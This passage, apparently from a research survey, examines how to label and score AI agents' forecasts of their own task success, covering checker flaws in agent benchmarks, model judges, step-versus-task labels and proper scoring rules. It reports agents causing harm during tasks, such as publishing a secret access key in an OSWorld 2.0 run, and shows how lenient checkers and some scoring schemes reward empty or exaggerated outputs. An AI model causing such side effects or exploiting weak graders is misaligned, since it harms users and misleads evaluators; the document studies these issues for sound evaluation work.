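In the broadest audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the grading didn't reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. A partly different set of seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts.

In the airline section of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The agent should refuse, but the checker confirms only that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty replies therefore passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. If the empty agent correctly reported a 0% chance of helping the customer on every task, it would look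 underconfident by 38 percentage points.

The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench*, has kept much of this weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested the checkers for 146 of its airline and banking tasks on runs they knew to be correct or wrong. Only 89 checkers accepted every correct run and rejected every wrong one. On 23 airline tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33 tasks, the checkers rejected an idle agent but accepted some near-misses, such as a run with one required step missing. They caught only 53% of these near-misses on average. Faulty labels may explain part of the wide spread in AUROC that Bouchard and Chauhan found on the airline tasks, though nobody appears to have tested this.

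Programming benchmarks have had the closest scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks that human experts selected from 1,699, and Epoch AI once estimated that only 5 to 10% of them were flawed. However, in *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later added tests that target plausible wrong fixes and code the original tests didn't check. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

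That 20% is a share of passing patches, whereas $a$ is a share of failing ones and is much larger. If the new tests are right, the leading agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the old tests passed it on 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, so $a$ is about 0.44 for this agent.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their own new tests required a particular behaviour of the reference solution. They fixed these cases before the main experiment, but the rejection rate still depends on the assumptions behind the remaining tests.

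OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that the task never mentions, while others pass incomplete fixes. An automated review with a final human judgement marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. Experienced engineers, five per task, marked 249, so the audit's own estimate is uncertain by several percentage points.

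Tests can also measure something other than the success an agent is asked to forecast. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest from September 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers rejected some because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others because of poor style. The tests are right to pass a working patch with poor style if "success" means a working fix, but not if it means a patch that the project would accept. An agent can't forecast well unless it knows which meaning applies. METR also notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human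 contributor would.

Audits differ on whether checkers are more often too lenient or too strict. Zhang and colleagues found more leniency than strictness in the six benchmarks they examined. For Agents' Last Exam, 158 suspected faults remained after review by a second model, of which 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a set of software-restoration tasks, with 24 defects that failed good work and two that passed bad work. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in the original OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. No general correction will work, so each benchmark needs its own estimates of $a$ and $b$.

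### Model judges

Model judges can accept correct work that a rigid rule would reject. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares 12 model judges with experts on more than 1,300 runs by web agents and finds that rule-based checks reject many runs that experts consider valid. A forecaster calibrated to the experts would look overconfident if scored by those rules.

But the judges also make errors. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, one model judges all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the same input twice, with random sampling turned off, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases of the reference answer. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted numbers that were 6% off.

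The score also depends on how the judge reads the run. *iOSWorld* (2026) tests phone agents with rubrics of 4 to 13 items. A judge that looked at each screenshot separately, and credited an item if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it, gave a mean score of 0.83, while human graders gave 0.70. A judge that read the whole run agreed better with the humans, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 instead of 0.51 to 0.61. Breaking the verdict into specific items may also help. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a web benchmark, Odysseys, where judging by checkpoints came closer to human opinion than a single overall verdict did.

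One safeguard is to have people regrade a random sample of runs at each confidence level, including runs that passed. Regrading only the failures would reveal $b$ but not $a$. Sampling at each level also shows whether the error rates change with confidence. If they do, a single correction for all runs would be wrong.

### Success with forbidden side effects

An agent can complete a task and do damage on the way. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a project as requested but published a secret access key with it. In another, it saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway.

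A checker that tests only for the requested result will miss unwanted changes elsewhere, so Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking parts of the environment that should have stayed the same. Benchmarks handle violations differently. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which has agents edit presentations, deducts credit for unnecessary edits. *CAP* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, marks some rubric items as critical and averages the rest only if the agent passes those. OSWorld 2.0 publishes safety findings separately from the main score.

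Deducting points for harm gives a poor basis for a forecast, because a run that leaks a key but is otherwise perfect could get the same score as a harmless run that is slightly incomplete. Labeling completion and harm separately distinguishes these runs, but separate forecasts of the two don't determine the chance of finishing without harm. If an agent gives itself an 80% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of finishing without harm could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how much of the harm occurs in runs that finish. An evaluator who needs that number can ask the agent for it directly and label whether each run finished without harm.

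### Requests that reasonable judges read differently

Some disagreement remains even when nobody has made a mistake. METR also showed its reviewers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of these patches at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about the last part of the work.

METR adjusts for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, which amounts to setting $b=0.32$ and $a=0$ in the formula above. This assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, METR's adjusted figures overstate the true share of good patches.

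When reviewers disagree about whether a task succeeded, even the best possible forecaster can't bring the expected Brier score down to zero. Suppose 68% of qualified reviewers would accept a given patch, and the label comes from one of them at random. The best forecast is 0.68, and its expected Brier score is $0.68\times0.32$, or about 0.22. A forecaster who knows everything about the patch therefore scores only slightly better than one who always says 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25.

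Using a panel reduces this noise but changes the event being forecast. If nine reviewers decide independently, each with a 68% chance of accepting, a majority accepts about 87% of the time. A forecast of 0.68, which is right for a single reviewer, is 19 points too low for the panel. Evaluators therefore have to tell the agent who will judge the work. The individual votes are also worth keeping because they show how much of the error comes from disagreement among reviewers.

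When a request is unclear, the task can give the agent a way to clarify it. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who knows certain facts and answers when asked. The label can then be strict, because the agent could have asked instead of guessing. Real users are less predictable, and their complaints or silence are a much weaker label than a benchmark score.

### For and against the binary label

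People who act on a forecast usually need to know whether one event will happen. A customer who wants a seat to Seattle gets nothing from a booking that is four fifths complete. A binary label also lets anyone check a forecast of "70%" against observed frequencies. Partial credit depends on how a benchmark's designers divided the task and weighted the parts, so an average forecast error of 0.1 on one benchmark has no clear relation to the same error on another. Agents can also earn partial credit with relatively little output. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and gained only about five points of partial credit, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. The agents differ most in how often they finish tasks, and a forecast of partial credit largely misses that difference.

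Binary labels discard most of the information in a long run. An agent that misses one of 27 checkpoints gets the same 0 as an agent that never starts. No agent in the comparison completed any of the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take a human more than 163 minutes. AUROC is undefined on those tasks because there are no successes to rank above the failures, and a forecaster that always predicts 0 is always right. Partial credit still varies on such tasks, so it can show whether the forecaster predicts how far a run will get.

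All-or-nothing grading also magnifies small checker errors. If each of 27 checks independently fails correct work 1% of the time, a flawless run passes all of them only 76% of the time. A perfect forecaster would then look 24 points overconfident about flawless runs, even though the average share of checks passed would drop by only one point.

A binary label for full success, defined in advance, is the better default because it matches the decision that most users of the forecast face. Evaluators should also keep the result of every check. Anyone can then score the same runs against a different threshold or a forecast of partial credit, and can correct the labels without rerunning the agent if an audit finds a faulty check.

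## Correct steps versus a successful task as the thing predicted

Even after an evaluator has defined a successful run, a confidence score given mid-run can refer to either of two events. At step 3 of the Seattle booking, 0.9 might mean that the flight search is probably right or that the customer will probably get a seat.

Published work often uses the term *process reward model* both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the whole task will succeed. These models score a solution step by step, usually in mathematics. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the score as the chance that a step is correct, and notes that other authors mean the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines a step's quality as the chance of a correct final answer given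 everything up to that point. For an agent, the chance of eventual success is the *continuation-success probability*, the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent continued many times from the same prefix.

### What counts as a correct step

Judging a single step requires a definition of "correct". At least four definitions are possible, and they differ in how much anyone can know before the run ends.

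| Step label | The step counts as correct if | What an observer knows right after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible action | the environment accepts the action | the answer, from the environment's reply |
| Local goal | the step achieves what it was meant to achieve | often the answer, but sometimes only later events reveal it |
| No move away from the goal | the remaining route to success is no longer than before | the answer only if a planner knows the full state, as in a simulator |
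| Success still reachable | at least one continuation would succeed | usually nothing certain |

Suppose the customer says "next Friday" and the agent searches for flights on the wrong Friday. The database accepts the query, so the action is admissible. The search returns flights for the date entered, so it achieves its local goal if that goal was to list them. The agent is no further from a correct booking than before, and success is still reachable. All four labels can therefore be 1, even though most people would call the step a mistake. If the agent then buys a non-refundable ticket for that date, the purchase is still admissible, but it moves the agent away from the goal and may make success unreachable.

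A successful run proves that success was reachable from every step in it, but a failed run doesn't prove that success was unreachable from its earlier steps, because a different continuation might have worked.

Human annotators usually apply a mix of these definitions. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of systems that grade computer-using agents, judges a step by whether it contributed to the run's success, and largely leaves out redundant actions because annotators couldn't identify them reliably. Under the annotation guide of *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators separately record what each step targeted, feasibly attempted, advanced and completed.

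*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative set of human labels. Two experts labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake. This rule makes labelling more consistent, but any correlation between step labels would partly come from the rule.

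| Task set | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that require looking up articles) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (research with web and file tools) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% |

Step correctness and the success of a run are related, but loosely enough that one can be a misleading guide to the other. Incorrect steps were roughly five to eight times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, so *CUARewardBench* goes too far in calling the two "orthogonal". Yet nearly two thirds of the steps in failed BFCL runs were correct. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model that Fan and colleagues tested, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make further mistakes.

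### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task forecast

Lin and colleagues show with a two-step example that multiplying the confidence scores of the steps can fail as a way to forecast task success, even when every step score is perfectly calibrated.

Confidence scores can be calibrated for each step and still give the wrong probability of task success when multiplied. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each a confidence of 0.5, so the step scores are calibrated. Their product is 0.25, which is the task's success probability only if the steps are independent. If one fair coin decides both steps, the task succeeds with probability 0.5 when both succeed on heads and fail on tails, and it never succeeds when step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails.

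Both patterns could occur in a booking. If an agent guesses which Friday the customer means, then searches and books for that date, the search and the booking will both be right or both be wrong. If an agent has to book an outbound and a return flight but has credit for only one, it can book either but not both.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates of the two steps and $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes. Then

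$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

With both rates at 0.5, this is $0.25+0.25\rho$, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for correlations of 1, 0 and −1. The range is much narrower when the steps are reliable. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, whatever their correlation, so the product of 81% is off by at most 9 percentage points. The product can be much further off when there are many steps, even if each one is reliable.

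The probability that every step succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates instead introduces an error. Lin and colleagues prove that this error is at most the sum, over all steps after the first, of the difference between how often the step succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded and how often it succeeds overall. Each difference grows as the step's success becomes more correlated with the success of all earlier steps, and as it becomes rarer for all earlier steps to succeed.

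The bound is of little use on long runs. For 20 steps that each have a 90% chance of success when all earlier steps have succeeded, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The argument also requires that one failed step makes the whole task fail, which isn't true of an agent that can repeat a failed search.

When success on one step is positively correlated with success on the others, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that all of them succeed. So if multiplying an agent's stated confidences gives far too high a figure, the likely cause is overconfidence about the individual steps. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by having a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. Only one condition, mathematics questions answered in a shared context,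 showed a measurable positive correlation. There, the model got all four questions right 42.0% of the time. Multiplying its actual success rates gives 37.2%, while multiplying its stated confidences gives 84.0%. Treating the answers as independent therefore lowered the estimate by about 5 points, and overconfidence raised it by about 47.

### Labelling a step by whether success is still reachable

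Lin and colleagues point out that the coin example relies on judging each step by its local goal. If a step instead counts as correct only when it leaves success reachable, then step 1 always fails in the version where the task never succeeds, even when it meets its own goal. Its confidence of 0.5 is therefore wrong, and the example no longer shows calibrated steps producing a bad forecast.

They conclude that this label removes the problem, but multiplying the scores can still give the wrong answer in the other version of the example. If both steps succeed on heads, each leaves success reachable half the time. The scores of 0.5 are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, although the task succeeds half the time. With this label, however, there is no need to multiply. Once success is out of reach it stays out of reach, so the last step's label is the same as the task's outcome,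 and a calibrated score for that step is a calibrated forecast for the task. Multiplying the success rates of all the steps can then underestimate the task's success rate but never overestimate it.

Nobody can normally see during the run whether any successful continuation exists, and estimating this is much the same problem as forecasting whether the task will succeed. A local goal is easier to check but gives less information about the outcome.

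### How strongly steps depend on one another

Few researchers have measured this dependence in working agents. Lin and colleagues did so in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B 512 times over 134 games, with a budget of 50 steps per run. The runs averaged 33.5 steps, and 51.4% succeeded. They then repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded in 31.7% of 416 runs. They also scheduled 512 runs for this model but discarded three batches of 32 because a call to the planner took more than two minutes. This may have removed some of the situations that were hardest to plan from.

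The simulator includes a hand-coded expert planner, and the length of the expert's remaining plan measures how far the agent is from the goal. In the main analysis, a step is correct if it doesn't make that plan longer. Of two stricter labels, one requires an admissible action, and the other, "strict progress", requires a step that brings the goal closer, judging by its name.

For each label, Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a step was correct and whether all earlier steps were correct. They compared only runs of the same game, about four per game for Qwen and three for Llama. Hard games produce mistakes both early and late, so comparing runs across different games would show a correlation even if no mistake caused another.

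| Step label | Correlation, Qwen | Correlation, Llama | 95% interval, Qwen | 95% interval, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No move away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.002 to 0.067 | −0.006 to 0.047 |
| Admissible action | 0.178 | 0.267 | 0.123 to 0.236 | 0.202 to 0.329 |
| Strict progress | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.304 to 0.478 | 0.119 to 0.404 |

The choice of label changes the measured correlation by a factor of ten. About 96% of steps pass the most lenient label, which leaves little variation to correlate with uncertainty. An action that the simulator rejects passes this label because it changes nothing, but it doesn't count as admissible. An agent that keeps repeating a rejected command would therefore produce a strong correlation under the admissibility label and none under the lenient one, though the published figures don't show how often this happened.

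Even the weak correlation matters after enough steps. Among Qwen runs that lasted 20 steps, 62.2% had never moved away from the goal, while multiplying the per-step success rates gives 49.0%. At 50 steps, the figures were 27.4% and 13.9%. The product was too low both times, as positive correlation implies. The 13-point gap at step 20 was within the theoretical bound of 23 points, but by step 50 the bound had grown to 76 points and ruled out almost nothing.

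A run can fail without taking a step in the wrong direction. The published counts imply that 311 of the 512 Qwen runs never moved away from the goal, and that about 68 of these still failed, apparently because they wandered until they used up their 50 steps.

At each step, the agents also stated the probability that their current action was correct and the probability that the task would succeed. Over the last ten steps of the budget, Qwen's forecast of task success was on average 42 percentage points too high, while late in the run its confidence in its own actions was 31 points too low. For Llama, the figures were 83 points too high and 13 points too low. Both models' confidence in their actions was too low at all 50 steps, but the error in their task forecasts changed considerably over the run.

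Part of the underconfidence about steps may come from how the planner labels them. The planner counts any action that does no harm as correct, but an agent asked about its current action may take "correct" to mean useful, and have good reason to doubt that it is. Low average confidence also doesn't mean the agents were good at noticing mistakes. At the step where they first moved away from the goal, both models had a mean confidence above 0.84 in their action.

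Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found a comparable split between tools. Agents became severely overconfident when they used web search, which returns noisy information, while tools that give definite feedback, such as a code interpreter, reduced miscalibration. In both studies, checking one kind of confidence would have been misleading about the other. The ALFWorld result comes from only one simulator and two fairly small open models, and its step labels depend on how one planner measures progress.

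### Uncertain steps that make no difference

Low confidence in an action can also be harmless. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, who described the robot gripper that opens and closes at random, give a two-step version of the same problem. At step 1, the agent always takes the action that guarantees success. At step 2, it chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and neither affects the result. These probabilities correctly describe what the agent will do, but multiplying the probabilities of the actions taken at both steps gives 0.5, even though the task always succeeds.

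This error comes from treating doubt about which action the agent will take as doubt about whether the action will work, not from correlation between steps. For example, a booking agent that is equally likely to look up the customer's profile before or after the flight search is uncertain about which to do first, even though either order works. Scores based on token probabilities are the most prone to this error. An agent that states its own confidence can in principle say that the order doesn't matter.

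Francis-Meretzki and colleagues conclude that calibration needs labels showing whether the task succeeded, and that records of what an expert would have done at each step are not enough.

### Labels made by re-running from a prefix

Researchers can label a step by continuing the run from that point several times and counting the successes, without judging the step itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to use the count. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, which estimates the probability that a continuation from that step will succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds.

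The hard label approximates "success still reachable", but it depends on how many continuations the researcher samples. If an agent has a 5% chance of success from some prefix, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. The same step's label can therefore change from wrong to right just because the researcher sampled more continuations. A soft label becomes more precise with more continuations, without being pushed towards 1.

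In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) used soft labels to test whether process reward models' scores are calibrated forecasts of a correct final answer. They took partial solutions to mathematics problems by six language models, had each model finish its own many times, and compared the share of correct answers with the score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading process reward model, gave each partial solution. The scores were usually too high. The ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a standard problem set, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems from AIME.

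The worst case was R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, where overestimates made up 97% of the squared error. Park and colleagues report that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. Their ECE figures support the claim about harder problems for five of the six models. The figures are mixed for weaker models, since the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, had the highest ECE on MATH500 but the lowest on AIME.

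A process reward model has no information about which language model will finish the solution, so one score has to serve for strong and weak models alike. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, make this explicit. Let $r$ be the score for a prefix, $q_A$ the chance of success if the model that produced the training labels continues, and $q_B$ the chance if the model now in use continues. Then

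$$r-q_B=(r-q_A)+(q_A-q_B).$$

The first bracket is the ordinary prediction error, and the second is the difference in ability between the two models. If the model used to produce the labels would finish correctly 80% of the time and the model in use 50% of the time, a score of 0.8 is exactly right for the first model but 30 percentage points too high for the second.

Qiao and colleagues tested both parts on problems that combine text and images. When the labels came from the original source, errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were larger on an unfamiliar geometry set. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. A forecaster trained on one agent's runs can likewise become overconfident if a cheaper agent replaces it.

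Retraining the scorer on continuations by the model whose success it predicts helps. Park and colleagues reduced the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07 by training the scorer to predict several quantiles of the success probability, so that it also gives a cautious lower estimate. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) has the same aim but uses a different statistical method. But a very low ECE after retraining may mean little. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, it fell to 0.004, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so always forecasting a probability near zero would do almost as well.

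Agents are harder to re-run than mathematical solutions. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file, after which nobody can return to the earlier state and try again. A simulator that can restore a saved state avoids this problem but requires many extra runs.

### Which target suits which use

Someone deciding whether to let a run continue, restart it or hand it to a person needs a forecast of whether the task will succeed. Such a forecast allows for errors the agent can repair and leaves out uncertainty that doesn't affect the outcome. It also doesn't require deciding which step was correct when several could have been acceptable, a problem Hathidara raises.

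A forecast of task success is a poor guide to whether the next action is safe. Before the agent calls `book_reservation`, the airline wants to know whether the flight, date and card are right. The agent may have only a 20% chance of completing the whole task because the customer also wants something impossible, and blocking a correct booking for that reason would make things worse. An agent may also be 90% likely to get the customer a seat and still be about to send the customer's details to the wrong address. For an irreversible action, the useful score is the probability that the action itself is right, with "right" defined to cover the harm in question.

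Step labels also have practical advantages. One run yields many of them, they can show where the run went wrong, and they don't change when another agent takes over. If an agent searches for the wrong Friday, that step is wrong no matter which agent finishes the booking, but the chance of success depends on the agent and on how many steps it has left. Step scores can be very accurate in mathematics, where it is often clear whether a step follows from the earlier ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples were enough to reduce the ECE of a model's step judgements from 0.073 to 0.011. Even in mathematics, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses labels only for the position of the first mistake, because "correct" can become ambiguous after that. This ambiguity is more common with tool-using agents.

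The two targets can be combined by measuring how each action changes the chance of success. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores an agent's steps partly by the expected chance of eventual success and partly by the progress from one step to the next. If the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after a booking call, the call hurt the task even if the database accepted it. Small changes are harder to detect. With 25 continuations before the action and 25 after it, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.14, so a drop of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise.

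For most monitoring of long runs, task success is a better main prediction target than the correctness of each step. Confidence in a step is worth scoring separately at the few points where the agent is about to do something irreversible. Evaluators who report that score also have to publish their definition of a correct step, since changing the definition alone moved the measured dependence between Qwen's steps in ALFWorld from 0.035 to 0.395.

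## Scoring a forecast that is updated at every step

An agent that forecasts its own success after every step of a fifty-step run produces fifty probabilities for one event. Each should match the continuation-success probability at that point. Write $H_t$ for the prefix up to step $t$ and $Y$ for the outcome label. The target is

$$q_t=\Pr(Y=1\mid H_t).$$

This target can rise or fall during a run. In the Seattle booking, suppose that three quarters of the dates customers ask about have a morning flight, and that the agent completes 80% of bookings when there is one and none when there isn't. Before the flight search, $q_t$ is $0.75\times0.8=0.6$. The search then raises it to 0.8 or drops it to 0. The agent's own actions also change the target, since searching for the wrong Friday lowers the chance of success and noticing the mistake raises it again.

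### A proper score for the whole sequence

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply a proper scoring rule to every forecast in the run and add up the results. If $c_t$ is the forecast at step $t$ and $\ell$ is a proper loss such as squared error, their *Trajectory Proper Score* (TPS) is

$$\mathrm{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\ell(c_t,Y), \qquad w_t>0,\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t=1 .$$

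Raghu and colleagues reverse the sign so that higher is better. All figures below are losses, so lower is better.

A forecaster minimizes the expected value of this score by reporting $q_t$, the probability that the run succeeds given the prefix, at every step. As with the ordinary Brier score, a forecast of $c_t$ raises the expected squared error at that step by $(c_t-q_t)^2$ above its minimum. Because the weights are positive, the expected total is lowest only when every one of these squared gaps is zero, so a forecaster can't make up for a false report at one step with a false report at another. This holds even though the forecasts share one outcome and the steps depend on one another, because we can calculate the expected loss separately for each prefix and then add the results.

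The same proof works for any strictly proper loss. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that the same forecast is best under all such rules, but that they penalize errors differently, especially near 0 and 1. Squared error is at most 1, while log loss, which is $-\ln c$ for a success and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a failure, has no upper limit. If a run fails, a forecast of 95% has a squared error of 0.90 and a log loss of 3.0, and a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 1 and an infinite log loss.

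### What the weights reward

The weights reflect which parts of the run matter most. Suppose a booking fails after five steps. One forecaster puts the probability of success at 0.4 at every step, so its squared error is always 0.16. Another starts too high and then lowers its forecast as the trouble becomes apparent, giving 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its squared errors are 0.49, 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01.

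| Schedule | Weights on steps 1 to 5 | Steady forecaster | Improving forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.160 | **0.142** |
| Linear, front-loaded | 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13, 0.07 | **0.160** | 0.216 |
| Halving at each step | 0.52, 0.26, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | **0.160** | 0.300 |
| Linear, back-loaded | 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.160 | **0.068** |

The improving forecaster scores better under uniform weights and the steady one under front-loaded weights. Honest reporting gives the best expected score under all four schedules, but the schedules rank imperfect forecasters differently, so evaluators have to choose one before they see the results. Raghu and colleagues use the linear front-loaded schedule by default because early errors can affect everything the agent does later. They recommend uniform weights when every prefix matters equally, and back-loaded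 weights when late confidence matters most.

The proof also requires weights that don't depend on how the run turns out. In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues set the weights for each run according to its length, and note that the theorem then applies within each fixed length. But a forecaster doesn't know the length in advance, and length is often correlated with the outcome. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 10 steps and the other half fail after 50. With linear front-loaded weights, step 1 counts for 2/11 of the score in a successful run but only 2/51 in a failed one. The forecast that minimises expected weighted squared error at step 1 is then 0.82, although the true chance of success is 0.5. Evaluators can avoid this by making each weight depend only on the step number and using the same maximum length for every run.

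### Scores that collapse the run to one number

Many evaluations reduce the sequence to a single confidence, such as its last, mean or lowest value. *Trajectory ECE* is the expected calibration error of that number. Raghu and colleagues prove that trajectory ECE can't distinguish an informative forecast from one that replaces each value with the average of its bin. In their example, half of all runs have a 20% chance of success and the other half have an 80% chance. Correct forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same ECE as a constant forecast of 0.5, but their expected Brier score is 0.16 instead of 0.25. ECE can also miss a loss of information within one bin, for example when a forecaster replaces correct forecasts of 0.62 and 0.78 with 0.70.

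When an evaluator collapses a trajectory's forecasts into one number, a Brier score on that number rewards informative forecasts, but it tests only that number. If the evaluator uses the last forecast, for example, an agent can forecast 100% at every earlier step without worsening its score.

Scoring the mean forecast can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Suppose $q_1=0.5$, and $q_2$ is 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. An honest forecaster's mean is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from $q_2$ and adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If the forecaster instead reports 0.9 when $q_2$ is 0.7, and 0.1 when $q_2$ is 0.3, its mean equals $q_2$ and it avoids this penalty.

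The minimum has a similar fault. In the same example, when the chance rises to 0.7, an honest forecaster's minimum is 0.5. A forecaster that starts at 1.0 and is honest afterwards has a minimum of 0.7, so its expected Brier score is 0.04 better. When the chance falls to 0.3, both get the same score.

These results matter most when someone trains an agent on the score or uses it to choose between methods. A Brier score on the final forecast is still appropriate if people will use only that forecast.

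### Results with one agent on three task sets

Raghu and colleagues tested the score with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. At each step the agent stated the probability that it would eventually solve the task. The tasks included HotpotQA, τ²-Bench and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The comparison below covers only runs with a known outcome. The recalibrated forecasts come from Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to outcomes on half the runs and applies it to the other half. The base rate is a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate.

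| Task set and forecast | AUROC | TPS, log loss | TPS, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (2,229 runs, 84% succeed), raw | 0.701 | 0.569 | 0.178 |
| StrategyQA, recalibrated | 0.709 | 0.425 | 0.128 |
| StrategyQA, base rate | 0.500 | 0.436 | 0.133 |
| τ²-Bench (201 runs, 44% succeed), raw | 0.623 | 6.351 | 0.543 |
| τ²-Bench, recalibrated | 0.611 | 0.679 | 0.243 |
| τ²-Bench, base rate | 0.500 | 0.687 | 0.247 |
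| HotpotQA (1,529 runs, 58% succeed), raw | 0.556 | 2.642 | 0.356 |
| HotpotQA, recalibrated | 0.544 | 0.677 | 0.242 |
| HotpotQA, base rate | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.243 |

On all three task sets, the raw forecasts were worse than a constant. Recalibration corrected most of the error while hardly changing the ranking. On *τ²-Bench*, the agent mostly stated 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, and recalibration turned these into about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. The log loss fell by 5.67, about 43 times the standard error of the change, while AUROC moved by about 0.01. (AUROC would not have changed at all with a single curve, but the two halves used slightly different ones.)

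The recalibrated forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate, so the agent's confidence contained little information about which runs would succeed. Their squared error was lower than the base rate's by about 4% on StrategyQA, 2% on *τ²-Bench* and less than 1% on HotpotQA. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds here to almost no improvement in the probabilities.

The size of the drop in log loss also depends on an arbitrary margin. To avoid infinite losses, Raghu and colleagues kept every forecast at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, so a forecast of 100% on a failed run had a loss of 13.8. With a margin of 1%, the maximum loss would have been 4.6, so the average could not have been 6.35. Squared error doesn't need a margin, and it also fell by a large amount, from 0.543 to 0.243.

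Raghu and colleagues also tried a bounded, asymmetric score called Beta(2,4). Under their formula, the penalty for zero confidence in a run that succeeds is 1/30, twice the 1/60 penalty for complete confidence in a run that fails. They suggest that this kind of asymmetry can emphasise overconfidence on runs that fail, but that requires swapping the two parameters.

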